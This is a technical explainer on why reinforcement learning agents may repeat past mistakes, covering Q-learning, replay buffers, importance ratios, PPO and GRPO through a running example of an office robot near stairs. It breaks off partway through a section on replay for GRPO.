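# Why reinforcement learning agents repeat past mistakes, and what episodic memory would add

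## How a reinforcement learning agent learns, and three ways to learn from a mistake

Reinforcement learning is a branch of machine learning in which a computer program, the agent, learns by trial and error which actions bring it the most reward. The agent acts, receives a numerical reward for the result, and adjusts its behaviour to make higher rewards more likely, without being shown the right answers. Researchers have used the method to train programs that beat the best human players at backgammon and Go, to control robots and, more recently, to tune language models.

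An agent's behaviour changes thousands of times during training. The usual algorithms don't record which version of the agent did what, how it turned out, or what changed afterwards. The strong form of the complaint about this is that such an agent cannot learn from its past mistakes at all without something like human episodic memory, the memory of particular events. Whether that is right depends on what "learning from a mistake" means, and distinguishing the possible meanings requires a rough understanding of how the agent learns.

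### States, actions and values

Suppose a robot carries parcels from a mailroom to the desks on one floor of an office. The short route passes an open staircase, and a longer one goes through the kitchen. In the vocabulary of *Reinforcement Learning* (Sutton and Barto, 2018), the field's standard textbook, the robot is in some state at each step (its position, speed, battery charge and whatever else its sensors report). It takes an action, such as rolling forward or turning back. It then receives a reward, a single number on a scale its designers chose, such as −1 for every step it takes and −100 for a fall down the stairs. The state, action, reward and next state together make up one transition.

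The robot's goal is a high total of reward over the whole trip. That total is the return:

G = R₁ + γR₂ + γ²R₃ + …

R₁ is the next reward, R₂ is the one after it, and γ (the discount rate, between 0 and 1) makes distant rewards count for less. Suppose γ is 0.9 and the robot makes a careless turn that ends in a fall on the third step. The return from that turn is −1 − 0.9 − 81 = −82.9, although its immediate reward was only −1. Much of the difficulty of reinforcement learning comes from this delay between an action and its consequences.

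A policy, written π(a|s), is the rule that gives the probability of each action a in each state s. Today it is usually a neural network. Training keeps changing it, and a policy version is the policy as it stood at one point along the way. The value of an action under a policy is the return to expect from it:

q_π(s, a) = the average return after taking action a in state s and following π from then on

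The subscript π matters because the value of rolling forward beside the stairs depends on how the robot steers afterwards. The same action in the same spot can therefore be a mistake for one version of the policy and a sensible choice for a later one.

Nobody hands the agent the true values, so it works with estimates, written Q(s, a), and improves them as it goes. Q-learning, one of the most widely used methods, does this after every step with the rule

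Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + α [ r + γ max Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a) ]

The arrow means "replace by". The term r + γ max Q(s′, a′) is a new guess at the action's value. It adds the reward just received, r, to the value of the best action a′ in the next state s′, discounted by γ. The bracket is the gap between the new guess and the old one, and the step size α sets how much of that gap to close.

With numbers: beside the stairs, the estimate for "forward" is −5 and the estimate for "turn back" is −12, so the robot goes forward. It falls. The run ends there, no further reward follows, and the fresh guess is simply −100. With α = 0.1 the estimate moves a tenth of the way, from −5 to −14.5. That is still far from −100, but it is already below −12, and the next time the robot stands there it will turn back. (Most of the time, anyway. Agents of this kind usually take a random action now and then, so as to find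 out about alternatives they would otherwise never try.)

### From a table to a neural network

So far the estimates could sit in a table with one entry per state and action. Real problems have too many states for that. Backgammon has about 10²⁰, and Sutton and Barto point out that a program can only ever visit a tiny fraction of them. The usual remedy is to compute Q(s, a) with a neural network whose adjustable numbers, its parameters θ, are far fewer than the states. Learning then means changing θ, and Q-learning's rule becomes a gradient step:

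θ ← θ + α [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

The target y is the same fresh guess as before. The gradient ∇Q lists, for each parameter, how fast the estimate rises as that parameter increases. After the fall, the bracket is negative, so the step moves every parameter in the direction that lowers the value of "forward" beside the stairs.

But those parameters also produce the values of every other state, so a fall at one staircase lowers the value of rolling toward a similar staircase on another floor, where the robot has never been. This generalization is the reason for using a network. Because the parameters are shared, later training on corridors and doorways can also shift the staircase value again, with no new experience of stairs.

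A much simpler example in Sutton and Barto shows that when states share parameters, the learned values fit the frequently visited states best. A marker wanders at random along a line of 1,000 positions, and the learner estimates their values with only ten numbers, one for each block of 100 neighbouring positions. Each number leans toward the true values of the positions in its block that the marker visits most. In the leftmost block, position 100 counts more than three times as heavily as position 1, so the estimate leans toward position 100's value and is too high for position 1.

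### On-policy and off-policy learning

An agent can learn from what it is doing now or from what some other policy did. Write π for the policy that the agent is trying to evaluate or improve, and b for the policy that produced the experience. Then

on-policy learning: b = π

off-policy learning: b may differ from π

In practice, people still call learning on-policy when the experience comes from a version of the agent that is a few updates old. Off-policy learning can use experience from much older versions, a human driver, or a different robot.

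The difference shows up in an example from Sutton and Barto that resembles the robot's staircase. An agent must cross a grid whose lower edge is a cliff. Each step gives a reward of −1, and stepping off the cliff gives −100 and sends the agent back to the start. Sutton and Barto ran two algorithms on it, Q-learning and Sarsa, each with a 10% chance of acting at random on any step. Q-learning is off-policy, so its target uses the value of the best next action, whatever the agent does next. Sarsa, its on-policy counterpart, uses the value of the action actually taken. Q-learning learned the values of the shortest path, right along the edge, and its random moves occasionally sent it off the cliff. Sarsa's values took the random moves into account, so it learned a longer path further from the edge and collected more reward during training.

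Q-learning's falls here are repeated mistakes, but they aren't caused by forgetting. Its values were correct for an agent that never moves at random, but this agent sometimes does. If the random moves gradually decrease to zero, both algorithms settle on the short path and the falls stop. A repeated disaster therefore doesn't by itself show that an agent failed to learn, and an experiment on repeated mistakes has to rule out exploration as the cause.

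Old experience raises a statistical problem too. Returns collected under b show how well b does, and the agent wants to know how well π does. The standard correction multiplies each return by the importance ratio:

ρ = π(a|s) / b(a|s)

For a sequence of several steps, the agent multiplies the steps' ratios together. It doesn't need to know how the world works, because the probabilities of the world's responses appear in both the numerator and the denominator and cancel. The method only works if b sometimes took every action that π might take.

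Suppose an old version of the robot rolled forward beside the stairs half the time, and the current version does so one time in twenty. The ratio of the current probability to the old one is 0.05 / 0.5 = 0.1, so an old fall counts for a tenth as much when the agent estimates how well the current policy does from that spot. If the current version never rolls forward there, the ratio is zero and the fall drops out of the estimate. This is statistically correct, since a policy that never takes the action never causes that fall. But the better an agent has learned to avoid a mistake, the less the record of that mistake affects the estimate.

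Ratios can also be very large, which makes the estimates erratic. Sutton and Barto give a task with one state and two actions in which the correct answer is exactly 1, and the simplest form of the correction still had not settled on it after millions of runs. One-step Q-learning does not need the ratio because it uses only what followed a given action in a given state, which does not depend on which policy chose the action.

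### Episodes and episodic memory

The word "episode" can be confusing because two fields use it differently. In reinforcement learning, an episode is one run of a task, from a starting state to an end. For the robot, that is one delivery or one fall. The world then resets, and the next episode begins independently of how the last one ended. An agent can complete a million episodes in this sense without having any episodic memory.

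The term "episodic memory" comes from psychology. *Experience Replay Algorithms and the Function of Episodic Memory*, by the philosopher Alexandria Boyle, recounts that Endel Tulving introduced it in 1972 to distinguish memory of events (what happened, where and when) from semantic memory, the store of facts and word meanings. Knowing what, where and when turned out to be a poor test, because plenty of people know what happened at Hastings, and when, without remembering the battle, and someone can remember an event after forgetting its place or date. Tulving and others later put more weight on the feeling of reliving the past. Software plausibly has no such feelings, so Boyle describes episodic memory by its content instead, as a detailed record of a single event that includes the order of its parts and the rememberer's own role, and is recalled as a whole.

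For an artificial agent, it is enough to define episodic memory by its function, as a store of particular past events that the agent can retrieve individually when making a decision. The retrieval condition excludes some things that look like episodic memory, such as the replay buffer in DQN, DeepMind's 2015 program that learned to play Atari games. The buffer stored past transitions, from which DQN drew its training examples. Boyle argues that these records resemble human episodic memories in several respects. But DQN used them only for training, whereas people also recall memories to choose what to do next.

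### Three senses of learning from a mistake

Suppose the robot falls down the stairs on Monday. "It learned from its mistake" could mean any of these:

- Correction: the value, or the probability, of the action that led to the fall goes down.
- Retention: it stays down, weeks later, when the robot has long since stopped falling.
- History: the agent has access to the fact that an earlier version of itself fell, to what policy that version followed, and to what change put an end to the falls.

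Standard algorithms are designed for correction, and they achieve it often enough that it is false to say these agents cannot learn from mistakes. One fall moved the robot's estimate from −5 to −14.5 and changed its route. Sarsa moved away from the cliff because of the penalties it received for falling. How fast correction works when the mistake is rare is still an open question, but nobody seriously doubts that it happens, and the dispute is about retention and history.

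An agent can retain a lesson without remembering the event, as long as its value for the bad action stays low. In a table, the value stays low almost by default, because the entry for "forward" beside the stairs changes only when the robot goes forward there again. A network is less stable, according to *Combating Reinforcement Learning's Sisyphean Curse with Intrinsic Fear* (Lipton, Azizzadenesheli and colleagues, 2018). Once the agent avoids the disaster, examples of it become a vanishing share of the training data, and the network becomes vulnerable to catastrophic forgetting, in which it loses what it had learned about situations that no longer come up. The paper adds that a larger penalty does not prevent this in a typical DQN, because the penalty has no effect once the bad examples leave the buffer. Such an agent could learn the lesson correctly, forget it, and repeat the mistake many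 times.

History requires more than either of the other two, and its benefit is less obvious. Without it, an agent can keep counting mistakes it would no longer make. Sutton and Barto describe a simple table-based algorithm, Monte Carlo ES, which estimates the value of an action by averaging all the returns that ever followed it, whatever policy produced them. It starts each run from a randomly chosen state and action, so it keeps trying every action in every state. Suppose the robot's first ten trips past the stairs end in falls, at −100 each, because the early policy takes the corner too fast. Then the steering improves, and every later trip past the stairs returns −5. The kitchen route returns −12. The average needs 126 safe trips before it rates the stairs above the kitchen, because it still includes the ten falls under the early policy.

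A fixed step size, as in the Q-learning rule, discounts old results faster. With α = 0.1 and a starting estimate of −5, only 21 safe trips are needed to outweigh the same ten falls. But 21 lucky trips would outweigh them just as quickly if the falls had been caused by an occasionally wet floor rather than bad steering. Both methods reduce the whole past to a single number, which isn't enough to tell whether the policy has improved or the agent has just been lucky. A record of which version of the policy was in use at each fall, and of what changed before the falls stopped, might make it possible to tell.

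Such a record could be useful during training, when the agent's values are often wrong. The robot at the stairs, for example, has very little evidence for choosing between two explanations for its own falls. In the standard theory, a state must contain everything about the past that affects the future. If it does, and the agent's values are correct, the record adds nothing, because the best action now is the same whoever fell on Monday and for whatever reason. The theory still allows an agent to use its history. Sutton and Barto allow part of a state to consist of memory of past sensations, so a designer could give the agent a log of its earlier versions and their accidents, although the usual algorithms do not include one.

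## What a replay buffer keeps and what it discards

Suppose the office robot learns by the same method as DQN, and it falls down the stairs on Monday morning. The fall is stored as one entry in the replay buffer. The robot keeps nothing else from the event, except any changes that training on this entry makes to the network.

### From the fall to the overwriting

DQN records each transition as a tuple (s, a, r, s′). For the robot's fall down the stairs, s is its position and speed at the top, a is "forward", r is −100, and s′ is where it lands. Working code usually adds a flag for whether the episode ended there, as in *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026).

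The buffer has a fixed number of slots, normally one million. The program fills them in a circle, so each new transition overwrites the oldest. In *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2013), the original description of DQN, the program draws its training examples uniformly at random. Every entry has the same chance of coming up, whether it holds a fall or a metre of empty corridor. The usual number of draws is 32, as in *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* (2019), and the program makes one update after every four steps. For each entry it computes a target,

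y = r + γ max Q(s′, a′; θ⁻)

or simply y = r if the episode ended there. It then moves the network's parameters by the average, over the 32 entries, of

α [ y − Q(s, a; θ) ] ∇Q(s, a; θ)

This is the same Q-learning step as before, except that it computes the target with θ⁻, a slightly older copy of the parameters. The program refreshes θ⁻ only occasionally so that the target stays fixed between updates.

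An entry lasts for a million steps. In that time the program makes 250,000 updates and 8 million draws, so it uses each entry eight times on average. The first use can be a long time coming, though. Zhang and Sutton (2017), in *A Deeper Look at Experience Replay*, worked out the chance that a new transition comes up within k steps if the buffer has m slots and the program makes one draw per step:

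1 − (1 − 1/m)ᵏ

DQN averages eight draws per step, so the exponent becomes 8k, and the chance that the fall has never been drawn drops to one half after about 87,000 steps. If the robot takes one step a second around the clock, that is about a day, so on Tuesday morning there is an even chance that Monday's fall has had no effect on the network. A new transition overwrites the record of the fall late on Friday of the following week.

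Atari experiments also discard detail from the reward. *Deep Reinforcement Learning with Decorrelation* follows DQN and clips every reward to its sign, +1, 0 or −1, because this makes training more stable. Clipping would ruin the office robot's training, because a fall would score −1, the same as any ordinary step. Since a fall also ends the run, the robot would get a higher total reward by falling early than by finishing a long delivery. Replay doesn't require clipping, and a sensible designer would leave it out.

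### What the entry leaves out

A good deal of Monday morning is missing from (s, a, r, s′):

- The time. The order of the slots shows which transitions came first, but uniform sampling ignores the order. A fall from an hour ago and one from last week count the same.
- The policy version. The network changes after every four steps, so a full buffer contains the work of 250,000 versions of the policy, four steps from each, with no labels.
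- The reason for the action. If the robot moves at random 10% of the time, about 100,000 of the million actions are random ones. A fall from a random move looks exactly like a fall from a wrong estimate.
- What followed in the episode. The entry stops at s′. The next slot usually holds the next step, but the update above does not use it.
- What the agent later changed. Once the robot has learned to brake, the old entry has no link to the updates that taught it to.

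The buffer therefore supports correction, and retention while the entry lasts. It does almost nothing to support learning from history, as defined earlier, because the agent cannot find out that an earlier version of itself fell and a later one stopped falling.

### Why the designers left it out

These omissions are defensible because one-step Q-learning can use a transition whichever policy chose the action, provided the world's rules stay the same. Each time an old entry comes up, the program computes the value of the best next action from recent parameters, so the target is still fairly current. Zhang and Sutton cite the standard guarantee that Q-learning with a table of values converges under any distribution of data, provided that every action in every state comes up infinitely often and a few weaker conditions hold. Recording which version of the policy chose each action would not strengthen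 that guarantee.

Old entries in a replay buffer were generated with different parameters than the current ones, so learning from them has to be off-policy. *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning* gives this as the reason for choosing Q-learning.

Randomly mixing old and new experience also breaks up the correlations between consecutive steps, which tend to resemble each other. A network trained on an hour of corridor in the order it happened would adjust all its shared parameters to suit corridors. Random sampling also weakens a feedback loop in which the current policy determines the next data, which then determine the next policy. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, describes how this loop can keep an agent stuck in one region of a game.

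According to Google Research's *From Pixels to Actions*, switching off replay made the 2015 DQN program perform much worse. But how much an agent needs replay varies by task. Zhang and Sutton found that a small network in a grid world learned nothing without a buffer or with a buffer of 100 transitions. On Lunar Lander, a simulated spacecraft landing, their agent without a buffer was among the best.

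### Where the argument stops

The argument assumes a table of values, a one-step target and a world that doesn't change. The robot has a network instead of a table, so the mix of entries in the buffer affects which states it values accurately, as in Sutton and Barto's example of the 1,000 positions. The estimates can even diverge when a learner combines a network or other approximation, targets built from its own estimates, and off-policy data. Reinforcement learning researchers call this combination the "deadly triad", and DQN with a replay buffer has all three parts.

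A changing world is a more obvious problem. If the robot's motors weaken, old entries describe a machine that no longer exists. Yang, Thompson and Konidaris (2026), in *Characterizing Replay Retention Under Dynamics Shift in Model-Based Reinforcement Learning*, tested this on a simulated two-legged walker. The learner was DreamerV3, which trains a model of the world from its buffer, so outdated entries can teach it wrong predictions. They compared replay from the full history with replay from only the newest 10,000 transitions, and ran each condition five times:

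| What happened to the motors | Average return, full history | Average return, newest 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Strength halved for good | 177 | 323 |
| Strength switched back and forth | 481 | 290 |
| No change | 936 | 735 |

Discarding old data helped after a large permanent change, such as the motors losing half their strength, but hurt otherwise, even when the motors permanently lost 40%. With TD-MPC2, a different learning algorithm, discarding old data barely helped after permanent damage to one motor and still hurt performance a lot when the old conditions came back. These results suggest that discarding old data hurts more reliably than it helps.

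In the back-and-forth case, the age of a transition separated outdated entries from valid ones hardly better than a coin toss, because the oldest entries became valid again whenever full strength returned. Labeling each entry with the conditions at the time might have helped, but a date would have helped little.

### How much to keep, and how old

By 2017 a buffer of one million transitions had become the default for tasks from Atari games to physical robot arms, and Zhang and Sutton complained that nobody tuned it. In their grid world, a learner that stored its values in a table did best with only 100 transitions and learned more slowly as the buffer grew to 100,000. A learner that used a neural network did best with 10,000, and buffers of 100,000 or more kept it from finding the best route. Zhang and Sutton blamed the delay calculated above, saying that an important transition takes too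 long to have any effect. They added the latest transition to every batch, which removed most of the harm from large buffers in the grid world but did little in the Atari game Pong.

Liu and Zou (2017), in *The Effects of Memory Replay in Reinforcement Learning*, reached a similar conclusion with mathematics. They modeled learning as a continuous process in a toy game where an agent moves along a line and has to learn two numbers. With 10 draws per step, the best buffer held about 250 transitions. A smaller buffer made the estimates overshoot the correct values, and a larger one slowed learning. With 40 draws per step, more memory was better. The best buffer size therefore depends on the other settings, even in a game this simple.

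Enlarging a buffer does two things at once: it holds more transitions, and it holds older ones. Fedus, Ramachandran and colleagues (2020), in *Revisiting Fundamentals of Experience Replay*, set out to separate the two, with these definitions:

- Replay capacity is the number of transitions in the buffer.
- The age of the oldest policy is the number of updates since the agent produced the oldest transition in the buffer.
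- The replay ratio is the number of updates per step of new experience.

When a replay buffer is full, the age of its oldest policy, measured in updates, is the buffer's capacity times the replay ratio (the number of updates per environment step). The standard setting has a capacity of 1 million steps and a ratio of 0.25, or one update every four steps, so its oldest policy is 250,000 updates old.

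Fedus and colleagues varied capacity and age on 14 Atari games, with three runs per game. Their agent was Rainbow, which makes four additions to DQN. One of these, prioritised replay, draws surprising transitions more often. The table shows the median change in performance from the standard setting. Every agent made the same number of updates, so the replay ratio determines how much each one played.

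| Age of oldest policy, in updates | 1 million capacity: play | 1 million capacity: change | 10 million capacity: play | 10 million capacity: change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25,000,000 | 1/100 of standard | −77.4% | 1/10 of standard | −54.6% |
| 2,500,000 | 1/10 of standard | −56.8% | standard | +28.7% |
| 250,000 | standard | 0 | 10 times standard | +18.3% |
| 25,000 | 10 times standard | +16.9% | not run | not run |

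With a buffer capacity of 1 million, performance improves steadily as the oldest policy with data in the buffer gets younger. Fedus and colleagues suggest that newer policies spend more time in the parts of a game that matter, so their data are more useful. They may be right, but we can't tell from these results because the agents with younger data also played far more. The agent at −77.4% had a hundredth of the standard agent's experience.

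If the amount of play stays constant, the trend reverses. Rainbow scored 31.9% below the standard setting with a buffer of 100,000 transitions, which held data up to 25,000 updates old. It scored 28.7% above the standard setting with a buffer of 10 million, which held data up to 2.5 million updates old. For Rainbow, the benefit of keeping more experience outweighed any harm from its age.

The rule that younger data is better has an exception at a capacity of 10 million, where the agent with the younger data did worse (+18.3% against +28.7%) despite ten times as much play. The drop came from two games with very rare rewards, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye. Agents that trained only on data from their newest policies did not seem to find the reward. An old entry may be the learner's only evidence of a rare event, whether that event is a success, as in these games, or a disaster.

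A tenfold larger buffer barely changed plain DQN's performance (+0.1% at a fixed replay ratio and −0.4% at a fixed age). At least on Atari, this contradicts Zhang and Sutton's finding that a large buffer does harm. The question is still open. *Endpoint Replay* (2026) notes that large buffers almost always perform better in conventional reinforcement learning, but its own method did about as well on a pinball task with a buffer 50 times smaller.

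### n-step returns

What did Rainbow have that DQN lacked? Fedus and colleagues added Rainbow's four extras to DQN one at a time, on 20 games, and only one made a larger buffer worthwhile. When they removed the same one from Rainbow, the gain from a larger buffer disappeared. It was the n-step return, a target that adds up several real rewards before it falls back on an estimate:

y = r₁ + γr₂ + … + γⁿ⁻¹rₙ + γⁿ max Q(sₙ, a′)

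Here r₁ to rₙ are the next n rewards and sₙ is the state after them. Suppose γ = 0.9 for the careless turn from the first section, which ended in a fall on the third step. DQN's one-step target for the turn is −1 plus 0.9 times the estimated value of the next state. That estimate may still be too high, and the −100 for the fall reaches the turn only through later updates, one step at a time. The three-step target is immediately the full return, −82.9. An n-step return therefore includes some of what happened next, which the plain entry leaves out.

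The drawback of multi-step targets is that they depend on which version of the policy chose the actions. The old policy chose the second and third actions. If today's robot would brake after the careless turn, −82.9 is the wrong value for it. Importance ratios could correct for this, but Rainbow doesn't use them. Fedus and colleagues say the uncorrected version has no theoretical justification on off-policy data, yet it works. Even when they trained only on a complete log of another agent's 200 million frames of play, targets of more than one step beat one-step targets.

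They could only partly explain why. One idea was that n-step targets are more stable because they put less weight (γⁿ) on the learner's own estimates. But giving a one-step target the same low weight did not make larger buffers useful. Another idea was that sums of several rewards are noisy, and a large buffer evens out the noise. To test this, they turned off the Atari simulator's random repeats of the player's last action. With less randomness, larger buffers still helped, but less than before, as expected.

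### Skipping what the current policy would not do

Other researchers have put the policy back into the record. Novati and Koumoutsakos (2018), in *Remember and Forget for Experience Replay*, store the acting policy with each step, so that the learner can compute the importance ratio ρ between the current policy and the old one. Their method, ReF-ER, has two rules. It takes a learning signal from a transition only if

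1/c < ρ < c

where c starts at 5 and shrinks toward 1 during training. It also adds a penalty that pulls the current policy toward the policies in the buffer, and adjusts the strength of the pull so that no more than about a tenth of the buffer falls outside the limits.

This generally improved three kinds of algorithm on simulated walking and swimming robots. One was a form of Q-learning, which in theory should be least affected by which policy chose the actions. Skipping without the penalty gave unreliable results, because even small policy changes pushed many transitions outside the limits and left the learner with little to train on.

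In the earlier example of the robot at the stairs, ρ for the old fall was 0.1. With c at 5, the lower limit is 0.2, so ReF-ER skips the fall. By the method's formula, a skipped transition still contributes to the penalty. The −100 therefore no longer affects the update, but, oddly, the entry still pulls the policy slightly toward the version that fell.

An agent trained with ReF-ER can still learn to avoid a disaster in the first place. In one of Novati and Koumoutsakos's tests, a body in a simulated fluid had to stay in the wake of a moving cylinder, and drifting out of bounds ended the run with a reward of −100. One of the algorithms with ReF-ER learned to stay inside fastest. They didn't test whether the agent retains what it learned once its policy has moved away from the mistake.

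Staleness has also become a prominent concern in training language models, where an entry is a whole answer or a whole attempt at a task, and a few updates can change the policy a great deal. Ma, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *Freshness-Aware Prioritized Experience Replay for LLM/VLM Reinforcement Learning*, tested prioritised replay on models with up to 7 billion parameters, storing the training step and the acting policy's probabilities with each attempt. On a task of answering questions with a search engine, a model that learned only from fresh attempts got 50.8% correct. Prioritised replay that ignored age lowered this to 33.6%, while making priorities decay with age raised it to 74.2%. The result shows that old entries do damage when they have high priority, but they did not test uniform replay, so it is unclear whether old entries do damage in general.

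A transition's age is only a rough guide to how much the policy has changed since it was stored. Park and Chang (2026), in *Headroom-Drift Replay*, measure this change directly by comparing the probabilities that the old and current models give to the same stored answer, and they reuse only answers for which the difference is small. They also rank the stored answers by how much the model could still learn from them. Their method clearly beat unselective replay on mathematics problems, but on search tasks its average score was 0.3577 against 0.3548, a difference they attribute to noise.

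Simpler systems set a hard limit on the age of their data. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* (2026) describes a buffer that deletes any attempt older than a maximum age, and *ReFlow* (2026) describes a training system that accepts only samples from a set number of recent steps.

These methods record two of the things missing from DQN's record, the time and the policy version. They use this information to decide which old experience to leave out or give less weight, but they don't compare what different versions did in the same situation. *Policy as Data* (2026) comes closer to treating old versions as useful in themselves. Its ideal update depends on an average of the feedback that successive policies received, so past samples are part of what the learner is trying to fit rather than poor substitutes for fresh ones. A short history makes that average noisy,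 and a long one can bias it toward older policies. But the average still merges the versions, and the robot would need to keep them separate to tell whether its steering had improved or it had just been lucky.

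## What a policy-gradient update keeps and what it discards

Policy-gradient methods change the policy directly, making actions that turned out well more probable and those that turned out badly less probable. They use runs that the current policy has just produced and then delete them, so they keep no large store of old experience.

### The REINFORCE gradient

REINFORCE, which Ronald Williams published in 1992, is the simplest of these methods. Write τ for a complete run, P(τ; θ) for the probability that a policy with parameters θ produces it, and G(τ) for its return. The expected return is a sum over all possible runs:

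J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) G(τ)

No agent can try every possible run. But the gradient of P equals P times the gradient of log P, which turns the gradient of the sum into an average over the runs that the policy itself produces:

∇J(θ) = Σ P(τ; θ) G(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ) = average of G(τ) ∇log P(τ; θ)

The probability of a run is a product of the policy's action probabilities and the probabilities of the world's responses. Taking the logarithm turns this product into a sum, and the world's terms drop out because they don't depend on θ. What remains is

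∇J(θ) = average of G(τ) Σ ∇log π(aₜ|sₜ; θ)

where the sum runs over the steps of the run. The agent can estimate this from its own runs without knowing how the world works. In practice it first subtracts a baseline, usually the return it expects from that state. This leaves the average unchanged and makes the estimate much less noisy. The return minus the baseline is an estimate of the advantage, A, and each action then moves the parameters by

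α A ∇log π(a|s; θ)

Suppose a single parameter z decides what the office robot does beside the stairs, and the probability of "forward" is 1/(1 + e⁻ᶻ). At z = 0 that is 50%. The robot goes forward and falls, and the return is −100. The baseline is −20, so the advantage is −80. The gradient of log π for "forward" at z = 0 is 0.5. With α = 0.01, z changes by 0.01 × (−80) × 0.5 = −0.4, so this one fall lowers the probability of going forward to 40%.

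A second robot has the same z and the same baseline but never falls. Its trips past the stairs return exactly −20, so their advantage is zero and they don't change z. In the same batch, it makes ten trips through the kitchen, each with a return of −12 and an advantage of +8. The gradient for "turn back" is −0.5, so each kitchen trip moves z by −0.04, for a total of −0.4.

Both robots now have z = −0.4, although one fell down the stairs and the other made ten successful trips through the kitchen. If a technician repairs the brakes, only the first robot has a good reason to reconsider the stairs, but both will behave identically.

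A real policy has millions or billions of parameters, so an exact coincidence is unlikely. But the fall still makes only one of many small changes to the same parameters, and later training will change them again. Most training programs also keep running averages of recent gradients, which blend all the runs together and fade over time, and engineers often save logs and old copies of the network. The agent has no access to any of these records when it acts.

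### One cycle of PPO and one of GRPO

REINFORCE makes one update per batch of runs, which is wasteful. Proximal policy optimization, or PPO, dates from 2017 and gets several updates out of each batch. One cycle goes like this:

1. The current policy acts for, say, 2,048 steps. The program stores each state, action and reward, and the probability the policy gave to the action.
2. A second network, the critic, estimates the value of each state. The program compares the rewards that followed each action with these estimates to get its advantage.
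3. The program goes through the batch several times in small portions and changes the policy a little after each portion. It also trains the critic.
4. It deletes the batch and starts again with the new policy.

In the third step the policy is already moving away from the one that produced the data. PPO therefore weights each advantage by the importance ratio ρ and maximises the average of

min( ρA, clip(ρ, 1 − ε, 1 + ε) A )

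The clip function replaces any ratio outside the limits with the nearest limit. With the usual ε of 0.2, the limits are 0.8 and 1.2. Suppose the policy gave going forward a probability of 50%, and the robot went forward and fell. The fall lowers that probability only until it reaches 40%, where ρ is 0.8. Below 40%, the expression is constant, so the fall stops lowering the probability. Other steps in the batch can still lower it, because they share the parameters. The fall also changes the critic, so PPO keeps a small shift in the critic as well as one in the policy.

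Group relative policy optimization, or GRPO, is widely used on language models, among them DeepSeek's R1 reasoning model. It has no critic. For each question the model writes a group of answers, and a program scores each one, often simply 1 for correct and 0 for wrong. As Tian, Xie and Wei (2026), in *How Off-Policy Can GRPO Be?*, set it out, the advantage of answer i compares its reward with the rest of the group:

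Aᵢ = (Rᵢ − mean of the group) / standard deviation of the group

If two of eight answers are correct, the mean reward is 0.25 and the standard deviation is about 0.43. Each correct answer gets an advantage of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58. Every token (a word or piece of a word) in an answer gets the same advantage. If a wrong answer has 500 tokens, the update pushes down the probability of all 500, including the reasoning before the error.

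The updates then follow PPO's clipped formula. In a typical set-up, the program divides each batch of answers into four portions, makes one update with each, and then discards the batch. Over 4,096 updates, it generates and discards 1,024 batches. According to *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO*, generating the answers takes most of the computation in training, yet each answer contributes to only one update.

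Some failures do not change the parameters at all. If all eight answers to a question are wrong, their rewards all equal the mean, so every advantage is zero. A model that always fails a question therefore gets no correction from it.

### Why old runs lose their weight

Unlike DQN, which uses one-step Q-learning and can reuse old batches, REINFORCE needs runs from the current policy because its gradient is an average over them. To use an older run correctly, the program has to weight it by the product of the importance ratios of all its steps.

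Over a long run this product becomes extreme. Suppose the current robot has become slightly less likely to do each of the 100 things that led to an old fall, with a ratio of 0.9 at every step. The product is

0.9¹⁰⁰ ≈ 0.00003

A return of −100 now counts as about −0.003. Although no single decision has changed much, the fall has almost disappeared from the estimate. With ratios of 1.1 instead, the product is nearly 14,000, and one such run would outweigh all the others in the batch.

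The tiny weight is statistically correct, as it was for a single step. But it means once a policy-gradient learner has learned from old failures, replaying an archive of them with the correct weights would have almost no effect on it.

A common remedy for the huge products is to truncate the ratios, replacing any ratio above a cap with the cap itself. This makes the estimates steadier but biased. Suppose going forward beside the stairs returns −5 and taking the kitchen route returns −12. An old policy went forward 10% of the time, so its average return was −11.3. The current policy goes forward half the time, so its true average is −8.5. The uncapped ratios are 5 for going forward and about 0.56 for taking the kitchen route. If the program caps ratios at 1 and rescales the weights to add up to one, it estimates −10.8 from the old data, which is much closer to the old policy's average than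 to the current one's.

A cap also doesn't make the old falls count again, since it only lowers large ratios. The program could make them count by raising small ratios to some minimum, but then it would penalize the current policy for falls it hardly ever causes.

GRPO takes another shortcut by giving each token only its own ratio, not the product of all the ratios before it. This is harmless when the data are a few updates old. Tian and colleagues tested it on much older data by having a model make 1,024 updates on each batch instead of the usual four. With the standard limits of 0.8 and 1.2 on the ratio, clipping removed more and more of the data, and accuracy levelled off early. With looser limits of 0 and 5, the model learned quickly at first but collapsed partway through training.

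Tian and colleagues traced the collapse to old failures that the model had learned to avoid. It began when some token in a below-average answer had become less than a ten-thousandth as likely as when the model wrote it. Removing only these tokens from training did not prevent the collapse, but removing the tokens that came after them did. The current model would almost never reach those later tokens, but their own ratios of current to original probability looked normal, so GRPO kept pushing their probabilities down.

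μ-GRPO drops a below-average answer if any of its tokens falls under the threshold. It matched or beat standard GRPO on four of five models, and training took about two thirds as long on average. So old data are more useful to GRPO than people had assumed, as long as the program discards old failures once the model has moved far enough away from them.

### Replay for GRPO

Several groups have tried to reuse answers over shorter periods. *Rollout-Level Advantage-Prioritized Experience Replay for GRPO* keeps each answer in a buffer for at most ten training steps and adds old answers to a full batch of fresh ones. It prioritizes answers with a large positive or negative advantage, such as the one wrong answer in a group that was otherwise correct. The paper acknowledges that the replayed answers bias the gradient but does not correct the bias.

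Average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks rose by 0.6 percentage points for two smaller models and by 1.7 for one with 4 billion parameters. The larger gain is uncertain because results for that model varied between runs with a standard deviation of 2.25 points. Two simpler versions, which drew whole batches from a mixed pool of fresh and old answers, did worse than ordinary GRPO at that size.

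Park and Chang's Headroom-Drift Replay rates each stored group of answers by two measures. The first, headroom, shows how much the model could still learn from the group. It is an average over all the group's tokens of

1 − π(token) if the answer's advantage is positive

π(token) if the answer's advantage is negative

A good answer has headroom if the model is still unlikely to write it, and a bad one if the model is still likely to. The second measure, drift, is the average over the same tokens of

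[ log π(token) now − log π(token) then ]²

Squaring keeps increases and decreases from cancelling out, which could make a policy that had changed a lot look unchanged.

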